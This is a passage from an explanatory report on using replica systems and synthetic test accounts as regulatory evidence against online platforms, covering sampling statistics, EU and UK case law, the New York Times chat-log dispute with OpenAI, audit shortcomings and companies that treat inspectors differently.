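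Representative donors are the hardest to find. Suppose all 400 donors are aged 16 or 17, but half the users in question are 13 to 15. If the simulation is 4.5 points too high for the older group and 3 points too low for the younger one, the average correction should be −0.75 points and the true figure is 11.25%, well outside the interval. The researcher can weight donors to match the population's known ages, but only if every age group has donors. Weighting by age also doesn't help if the teenagers who agree to share their records see less harmful content than those who refuse.

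### Bounds without a real sample

Without any real users, nobody can calculate the correction, but it may still be possible to set limits on the true figure. One approach is to apply the simulation's result only to the users it plausibly covers. Suppose a published survey shows that 30% of teenagers use an app in roughly the way the simulated users do, and the simulation estimates that 12% of the videos they see are harmful. If all other teenagers see no harmful videos, the average for all teenagers is 0.30 × 12%, or 3.6%. If the others see only harmful videos, the average is 73.6%. The upper limit is too high to be useful, but the lower one would be enough for a regulator whose threshold is 2%, assuming the simulation is accurate for the 30%.

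Published totals can set upper limits for checking a replica. If a platform reports that harmful videos account for 2% of all views, then feeds that are at least 40% harmful can account for no more than 5% of views, because 40% of 5% is 2%. A simulation in which such feeds account for 20% of views must be wrong if the platform's total is accurate and uses the same definition of harm.

The builder can also run the replica with the mildest and the most extreme plausible users and report both results as a range of scenarios. The true value may lie outside that range, as with the two models of harmful sharing.

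If the regulator's threshold falls within the limits, the regulator needs real data, and a rough calculation shows how much. To estimate the correction to within a margin *m*, the number of randomly chosen users needed is about:

*n* = (1.96 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ *m*)²

With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a margin of 3 percentage points, the required sample is about 171 people. A regulator with the power to demand data could ask the platform for the records of that many randomly chosen users, with identifying details removed.

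## Disclosing the evidence and answering the company's objections

Once a regulator relies on a replica, the company will want to examine and challenge it. EU law gives the company a right to do so, and the European Commission lost a major merger case because it failed to respect that right.

### The merger ban that fell over an undisclosed model

In January 2013 the Commission prohibited UPS, the American delivery company, from buying its rival TNT Express. The decisive evidence was an econometric model that used data on prices and competition to predict how much the merger would raise prices. UPS had seen earlier versions and helped to fix technical problems in them. The Commission finalised the model on 21 November 2012, more than two months before its decision, but did not send UPS the final version.

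In *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2017), the EU General Court held that changes to the Commission's analysis of a merger were not negligible, and annulled its ban on the deal. The Commission had measured competition in steps to estimate how the loss of a competitor affects prices, then used a continuous scale to predict the merger's effect. The two sides had often discussed the stepped measure, but the judges found no sign that they had discussed using different measures at the two stages.

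UPS only had to show that it had lost even a slight chance of defending itself better, not that the Commission would otherwise have decided differently. The Commission argued that it had plenty of other evidence, but the judges pointed out how much had depended on the model. The Commission had provisionally found harm to competition in 29 countries, then cut the list to 15 because of later results from the model. If UPS had had the final version of the model, it might have persuaded the Commission to cut the list further.

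The Commission appealed and lost. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the appeal, *Judgment in Case C-265/17 P Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), companies must be able to comment on the models used against them, and the Commission should disclose the methodological choices behind those models. The court did not accept the need for quick merger reviews as an excuse for changing the substance of a model without telling the company. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the Commission could have avoided the problem by issuing a new statement of objections (the document that sets out its case) or a "letter of facts".

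UPS gained little from its victory. It claimed €1.7 billion in damages, but in 2022 the General Court found that the breach, though serious, had not caused the losses, as reported in White & Case's *Is the standard of claiming damages from the EU insurmountable?* The Court of Justice later dismissed UPS's appeal.

The General Court described the right to a defence as a general principle that applies in all proceedings, so it should apply if the Commission fines a platform based on evidence from a rebuilt version of its recommender. The officials in the TikTok case can keep their test methods from the public, but TikTok will probably need to see them if the final decision relies on them. Although a charity has no duty to disclose its methods to the company when it publishes a report, a regulator that adopts the charity's results does, and it can only do so if the charity kept proper records.

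### What the evidence file should contain

The file should let a hostile expert find the weak points without having to ask for anything.

| Part of the file | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | The target quantity, population and dates, and the step the regulator should take |
| Replaced parts | For each part of the deployed system, whether the replica used the real thing, a copy or an imitation |
| Code and settings | The exact version that produced the results, with every setting, prompt and model version |
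| Logs | What each account or run received and did, with times, and who or what labelled the content |
| Failed runs | Every account or run that started, including bans, crashes and exclusions, with reasons |
| Fidelity results | The noise floor, known-answer tests and comparisons with real users, including bad results |
| Limits | Claims the evidence can't support, and when someone should repeat the work |
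| Responsibility | Who commissioned, paid for, built, ran and checked the replica |

Researchers will be most tempted to leave out the failed runs. Suppose the charity with 60 synthetic accounts had started 80, and the app had banned 20 before they finished. Of the remaining 60, 45 received a run of sad videos, which is 75%. The rate for all 80 could be anywhere from 56% (45 out of 80), if none of the banned accounts would have received one, to 81% (65 out of 80), if all of them would have. The charity should report this range, because the company knows how many accounts it banned and will mention the bans if the charity doesn't.

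An opponent can't repeat the original experiment on a live feed, because the feed has changed, but they can repeat the analysis if the case file includes the raw recordings. UPS complained that it could not reproduce the Commission's results, and a platform should never have reason to make that complaint about a table of labelled videos. To show that nobody edited the recordings later, researchers can publish a digital fingerprint of each recording on the day they make the recording. Any later edit would change the fingerprint.

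Some material, including donors' viewing records and the self-harm videos, should go only to the regulator and the company's experts, under a duty of confidentiality. The names of test accounts also need protection while the accounts are running, because the company could ban them or treat them differently. Confidentiality can delay disclosure, but the company must still receive the final version in time to answer it.

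### Independent validation and a right to contest

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) worry that nobody takes responsibility when a simulation leads to a bad decision, because the developer, the organisation that paid for the simulation and the policymaker can each blame the others. They therefore want the official record to name the person or body behind every important choice, such as which scenarios to run and which outcomes to measure. They also argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and that the people it affects need a formal way to contest it.

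Luo and colleagues write about populations of language-model agents, but the same rules work for other replicas. The charity could let a university team choose the known-answer test and set the pass mark before anyone sees the results. The charity would still build the accounts, but it couldn't drop a test that went badly.

Luo and colleagues most want to protect the people whom a simulation imitates, who rarely have lawyers. They want these people to help choose the scenarios and behavioural assumptions, receive the results in plain language, and have a chance to dispute them before they influence policy. Teenagers, for example, could usefully criticise a script that plays every sad video to the end. They might also object to a remedy, such as an order to remove sad videos, if it would take away posts that some of them find comforting.

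Luo and colleagues go too far when they treat any difference between a model's results and a community's own reports as the model's failure. Teenagers know how they use an app, but few could say what share of the videos they watched last month were about sadness. If their estimates differ from a simulation's, viewing records should be used to determine which is wrong.

The paper argues for its conditions but does not test whether they lead to better decisions. Meeting them also costs money, so if regulators required independent validation before even asking a company for information, small charities could rarely prompt an investigation. It makes more sense to require validation once a regulator proposes a penalty or a redesign.

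Luo and colleagues also propose a public report on each simulation, which its developers would update as people use the simulation in new ways. The report would explain why the validation was sufficient, who should interpret the results, and where the simulation has succeeded or failed. They note that a provisional result can become an established baseline once it enters the official record, and the report would help prevent this. Without it, a regulator in 2028 might cite the charity's 75% as a known fact about teenagers.

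### The New York Times and 20 million ChatGPT conversations

A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how an objection about unrealistic users can lead to the data that would settle it. The New York Times sued in late 2023, and other publishers joined the litigation, alleging that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI asserted that the publishers had "hacked" the chatbot's responses to manufacture evidence, PPC Land reported. OpenAI was arguing, much as TikTok did about test accounts, that the publishers' prompts did not represent ordinary use.

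The publishers responded by asking for ChatGPT's conversations with real users. The Times originally wanted 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million. OpenAI said these would take about 12 weeks to anonymise, according to The Decoder (2025). It then proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the relevant ones. The publishers objected that this would not allow a fair analysis of how people use ChatGPT.

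Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with their claims. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

The 99.99% figure is less damaging to the publishers than it sounds, because it leaves up to 2,000 relevant conversations. A single one in which an ordinary user received a copied article would show that this can happen without "hacking". To estimate how often it happens, the publishers also need to know how many conversations were irrelevant. They don't need to read all of those, but they need to trust the search that identified them, because the company's choice of search terms could determine how many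 cases it finds.

Even finding nothing would be informative. If *n* randomly chosen conversations contain no cases, then with 95% confidence:

true rate < 3 ÷ *n*

For 20 million conversations, the limit is one case in about 6.7 million. A limit that low would refute a claim that copying is common, but it would still allow up to 150 cases in a billion conversations.

In March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Testing the current version could not replace those logs, because the filter would hide what the earlier version did.

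### Four objections and what would settle them

Companies make much the same objections to most replicas. Whether an objection succeeds depends on the claim.

| Objection | Defeats the claim when | Only narrows it when | Data that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users are unrealistic | It is about prevalence and nothing links the accounts to real people, or no person could behave like them | It is about what the system does to someone who behaves this way | How many real users behave similarly, and what they received |
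| It is the wrong version | A missing part could have caused or prevented the result | The researcher limits it to the version tested | Simultaneous tests of both versions |
| There are too few accounts | It is about a rate or a difference that chance could explain | It is that something happened, and a recording shows it | More accounts, or figures for randomly chosen users |
| It is out of date | It is about today's system, and the company has changed the relevant part | It is about a breach on stated dates | A dated history of changes, and a repeat of the test |

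When a company objects that the simulated users are unrealistic, a regulator can ask how many real users behave like them. TikTok, for example, could count the accounts with a stated age of 13 to 17 that finished at least 80% of the sad videos they received and skipped most others. A count of zero would mean that the charity's finding has little practical importance, while a count of 40,000 would supply the prevalence figure that the charity lacked. The regulator should set the criteria, because a company could get a count of zero by requiring an exact match with the script.

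Researchers sometimes answer this objection with a survey. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthetic accounts that began with Democratic or Republican videos received different amounts of partisan content. According to PsyPost, the researchers also asked 1,008 American TikTok users whether the political tone of their feeds had changed over the past year. The survey is weak support, because political feeds would change in an election year under almost any algorithm, and nobody can compare their feed with one they never saw. Donated viewing records would be much more persuasive.

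The same study shows how researchers can make a claim more precise before a company disputes it. An early version was titled *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). The *Nature* title refers only to "partisan content skews", and Hazem Ibrahim told PsyPost that the skew was mainly anti-Democratic content on Democratic-leaning accounts, not a general increase in Republican content. TikTok could rebut the general claim by showing that Republican accounts received little extra Republican content, but this would not rebut the claim about Democratic-leaning accounts.

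The objection that investigators tested the wrong version is usually the easiest to settle. When Meta complained that Proof News had tested Llama 2 and not the Meta AI chatbot, reporters could question the chatbot itself. The objection is harder to settle when the company has withdrawn the old version, because the company may be the only one that still has a copy or the logs.

Researchers often answer the complaint about too few accounts by pointing to thousands of posts. But posts on the same account are not independent of one another. A standard correction is:

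effective number of posts = total posts ÷ [1 + (posts per account − 1) × *r*]

Here *r* measures how alike posts on the same account are, from 0 if they are no more alike than posts on different accounts to 1 if they are all the same in the relevant respect. Suppose a team collects 4,000 posts and *r* is 0.05. If the posts come from two accounts with 2,000 each, they provide about as much information as 40 independent posts. If they come from 40 accounts with 100 each, they provide about as much as 670 independent posts. Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran 323 experiments in three US states, are much better protected against this objection than a team with two accounts would be.

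A company that calls a finding out of date often adds that it has fixed the problem. The company should provide evidence for this new claim. Even if the fix works, a regulator can still fine the company for the earlier period. But an order to change the system would be pointless if the company had already made the change, so the regulator should repeat the test before issuing one.

### What researchers can obtain under the Digital Services Act

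Article 40(12) of the DSA requires very large platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data. Most platforms provide it through a research API, which lets approved researchers search for posts and download information about them. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)*, measured how much of this data was missing from the APIs.

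Researchers used two synthetic accounts to record more than 4,000 posts from TikTok's For You feed during the 2024 US election campaign and Instagram's Explore feed before the 2025 German election. They saved everything the platforms sent to the browser, including data that users don't see. They then looked for the same posts through the research APIs and found about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

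The APIs supplied 17% of TikTok's data fields and 42% of Instagram's for the posts they did find. One Instagram post, for example, came to the browser with 236 fields, and researchers could get 100 of them through the API and 14 through Meta's search page. These percentages probably exaggerate the loss of useful information, because many of the fields are technical identifiers. The missing posts are a bigger problem. Meta excluded posts from smaller accounts, so a researcher studying whether harmful material comes mainly from little-known users would have a biased sample.

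Meta or TikTok could object that two accounts are too few. Two accounts are enough to show that public posts were missing, and it hardly matters whether they behaved realistically, since the API should return a public post no matter which account saw it. The objection does weaken the figures of 75% and 50%, because both accounts concentrated on politics and the gaps might differ for other subjects. Both companies have also changed their definitions of public data several times since the test.

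The European Commission fined X €120 million in a decision that covered poor access for researchers, and preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also broken the rule on researcher access. Bekavac and Mayer note that some platforms require researchers to submit drafts before publication, which is a problem for researchers whose drafts criticise the platform.

Even complete public data couldn't resolve the objection about unrealistic users, because it doesn't show who watched what. Article 40(4) covers non-public data. Researchers apply through the national regulator where the platform is based, and must belong to a research organisation and be independent of commercial interests. A university team could request anonymised viewing histories this way, but a newspaper or campaigning charity would probably need to work with such a team.

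### What regulators can demand

The Commission has much stronger powers. Under the DSA it can demand information, inspect a company's premises, and order the company to provide and explain its databases and algorithms. It can also appoint outside experts, who could include people able to check a rebuilt recommender against the original.

In the UK, section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for exercising its online safety functions, or for "deciding whether to exercise" them. Ofcom sent notices under this section to Meta, TikTok and X in February 2026. It asked for six kinds of information, including user numbers, content moderation data and the number of appeals by UK users against moderation decisions, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026). The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal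 challenge against British watchdog* (2026) adds that Ofcom wanted to know how many users had been exposed to harmful content, which a synthetic account can't show.

Meta, TikTok and X all challenged Ofcom's data demands in court. X called the demand "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October 2026. The companies had failed to show that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*.

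They argued, among other things, that Ofcom had used its general power to get around the limits of a more specific one, the Act's separate system of transparency reports. That system covers less information and could not take effect until June 2026. The judges replied that transparency reports exist mainly to publish information, whereas Ofcom wanted these data for its own work.

TikTok also argued that Ofcom had been "working in reverse" because it had wanted an in-house database since at least late 2024 and then looked for a reason to demand one. The judges accepted that Ofcom might have wanted the information in advance. But a regulator may start with a strong inclination as long as it keeps an open mind, and Ofcom had consulted the companies before issuing the notices.

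The ruling helps people who build replicas only indirectly. Section 100 covers the stage when Ofcom is still deciding whether to act, so a charity's evidence that something can happen could lead Ofcom to ask how often it does. The charity may never see the answer, because the judges thought Ofcom might not be able to publish the information lawfully, according to Administrative Court Blog. Ofcom could still check the charity's replica against the confidential figures and announce whether it passed.

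### Running the replica beside the real system

A regulator can settle several objections at once by supervising a test that runs the replica and the deployed system on the same cases. The test's design depends on which parts of the replica are imitations.

For a rebuilt recommender, the regulator could choose 1,000 real sessions at random. The company would supply the posts available in each session and the user's history, with identifying details removed, but not the order in which it showed the posts. The builders would rank the posts, and the regulator would compare their order with the real one. For a chatbot, the regulator would put the same questions to the replica and the public app at the same time. A synthetic account already uses the real recommender, so the regulator would compare its feed with the feeds of real users who behaved similarly.

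The builders should hand over a final version of the replica before the regulator picks the cases, so they can't adjust it to fit those cases. The company should preserve the relevant logs before it learns which cases the regulator has picked. Whoever labels the content should not know which system produced it. The regulator should run some identical pairs to measure the noise floor.

Both sides also need to agree in advance on how large a difference they will tolerate. The 95% interval for the difference is:

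(replica's result − real result) ± 1.96 × standard error

The replica passes only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 6 percentage points either way, the replica gives 30% harmful videos and the real figure is 27%. With a standard error of 1 point, the interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 5 points, so the replica passes. With a standard error of 6 points, the interval runs from about −9 to 15, so the replica does not pass. The run was too small to show whether the replica is accurate, and it would be careless to report the result as "no significant difference".

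Bekavac and Mayer's comparison of feeds with research APIs is a modest precedent that needed no supervision. Regulators can go further because they can require companies to cooperate. Section 100, for instance, lets Ofcom require a company to demonstrate its algorithms remotely in real time and to let Ofcom view test results.

The regulator should also test the replica against a past change to the ranking, if the company has kept data from before and after it, because matching today's order would not show that the replica's forecasts are accurate.

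### What the first company audits left out

A supervised run depends on the company's logs, and a regulator should not take those on trust either. The DSA requires very large platforms to hire an independent auditor every year. The first reports, on 19 companies, appeared at the end of 2024. Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reviews most of them and reports serious gaps.

KPMG's audit of TikTok left out several of the company's duties, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks and to protect minors. EY did much the same with Facebook, reasoning that the Commission was already investigating and might find evidence that the auditors lacked. The audits therefore omitted the subjects on which a regulator would most want a second opinion. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows these omissions.

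The audits often lacked any standard for judging compliance. EY's agreement with Meta ruled out legal interpretation, so EY mostly copied the text of the law and added Meta's own definitions. Auditors also did little testing. For one duty, EY submitted or inspected a single complaint on Facebook and confirmed that a receipt arrived. For recommender systems, EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give an opinion on how the algorithms were designed or worked.

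Better audits were possible. In its audit of X, FTI Consulting examined the company's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating X at the time, and reported that it had seen no evidence that the assessments were robust and effective. Holznagel acknowledges that X may also have had more problems to find.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, trace some of these weaknesses to methods from financial auditing. An auditor inspects documents, interviews managers and watches a procedure at one moment. This works for an approval process that stays the same until someone changes it. A recommender responds to each user, so the auditor can confirm that a safeguard exists without learning what a teenager sees after two hours of use. Solarova and colleagues recommend adding simulated users, which would make replicas part of the official audit. They build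 such systems themselves and so can be expected to favour the idea, but the gap they describe in current audits is real.

Solarova and colleagues also cite research on TikTok's explanations of why it recommends a video. For 34% of the videos shown to certain test accounts, TikTok's explanation was that the user had commented on similar videos, but those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have passed the platform. The platforms also pay their auditors, and Solarova and colleagues warn that this could bias the results.

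### Companies that recognise the inspector

A company can also mislead an inspector by giving them a better product than everyone else gets. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Uber's Greyball tool identified officials who were trying to catch illegal rides and showed them a false version of the app. Large companies have therefore done this with software, though these cases don't prove that any platform does it with a feed or a chatbot.

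A regulator can look for special treatment by running two sets of identical accounts and telling the company about only one. If the known accounts receive 10% harmful videos and the secret ones 25%, and the difference is well above the noise floor, the company needs to explain why. The cause may be innocent, for example if the known accounts used a test server with an older catalogue. Similar results are reassuring only if the company failed to spot the secret accounts, so the regulator should ask afterwards which accounts the company's bot detection had flagged. Donated records from real users are a stronger check, since the company can't easily know in advance who will donate.

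Ordinary experiments can also make what a user gets differ from what an inspector sees. New York's attorney general alleges that in 2023 TikTok ran "ghost" or placebo tests on Algo Refresh, a safety feature that was supposed to reset a user's recommendations. According to the lawsuit, thousands of users, including teenagers and children, thought they had turned the feature on but received a version that did nothing (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok allegedly compared them with users of the working version to see how the feature affected time on the app and advertising revenue. A product manager reportedly objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control.

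TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations. It said that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world.

The lawsuit also covers TikTok's reported control group, the 10% of US users who did not get a new safety feature. According to *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026), TikTok confirmed in court that part of its traffic may keep "the original experience" during tests, but denied that this makes the app less safe for those users. Such control groups are common, but telling users that they have a working safety tool when they don't is harder to defend. Any general statement that "users can reset their feed" would also be untrue for some of them.

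Either kind of experiment could mislead an auditor. A researcher who presses Algo Refresh on one account and sees no change can't tell whether the tool is useless or the account is in a placebo group. More accounts help only if the group is large:

chance of including at least one affected account = 1 − (1 − share of users affected)^(number of accounts)

If the placebo group were 10% of users, an auditor with 60 accounts would have a 99.8% chance of including someone from it. If the group were one user in 10,000, the chance would be 0.6%, and the auditor would almost certainly miss it and report that the tool works.

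Only the company's records can supply the missing information, so a regulator should ask for a list of every experiment running during the audit, the share of users in each group, and the group each test account belonged to.
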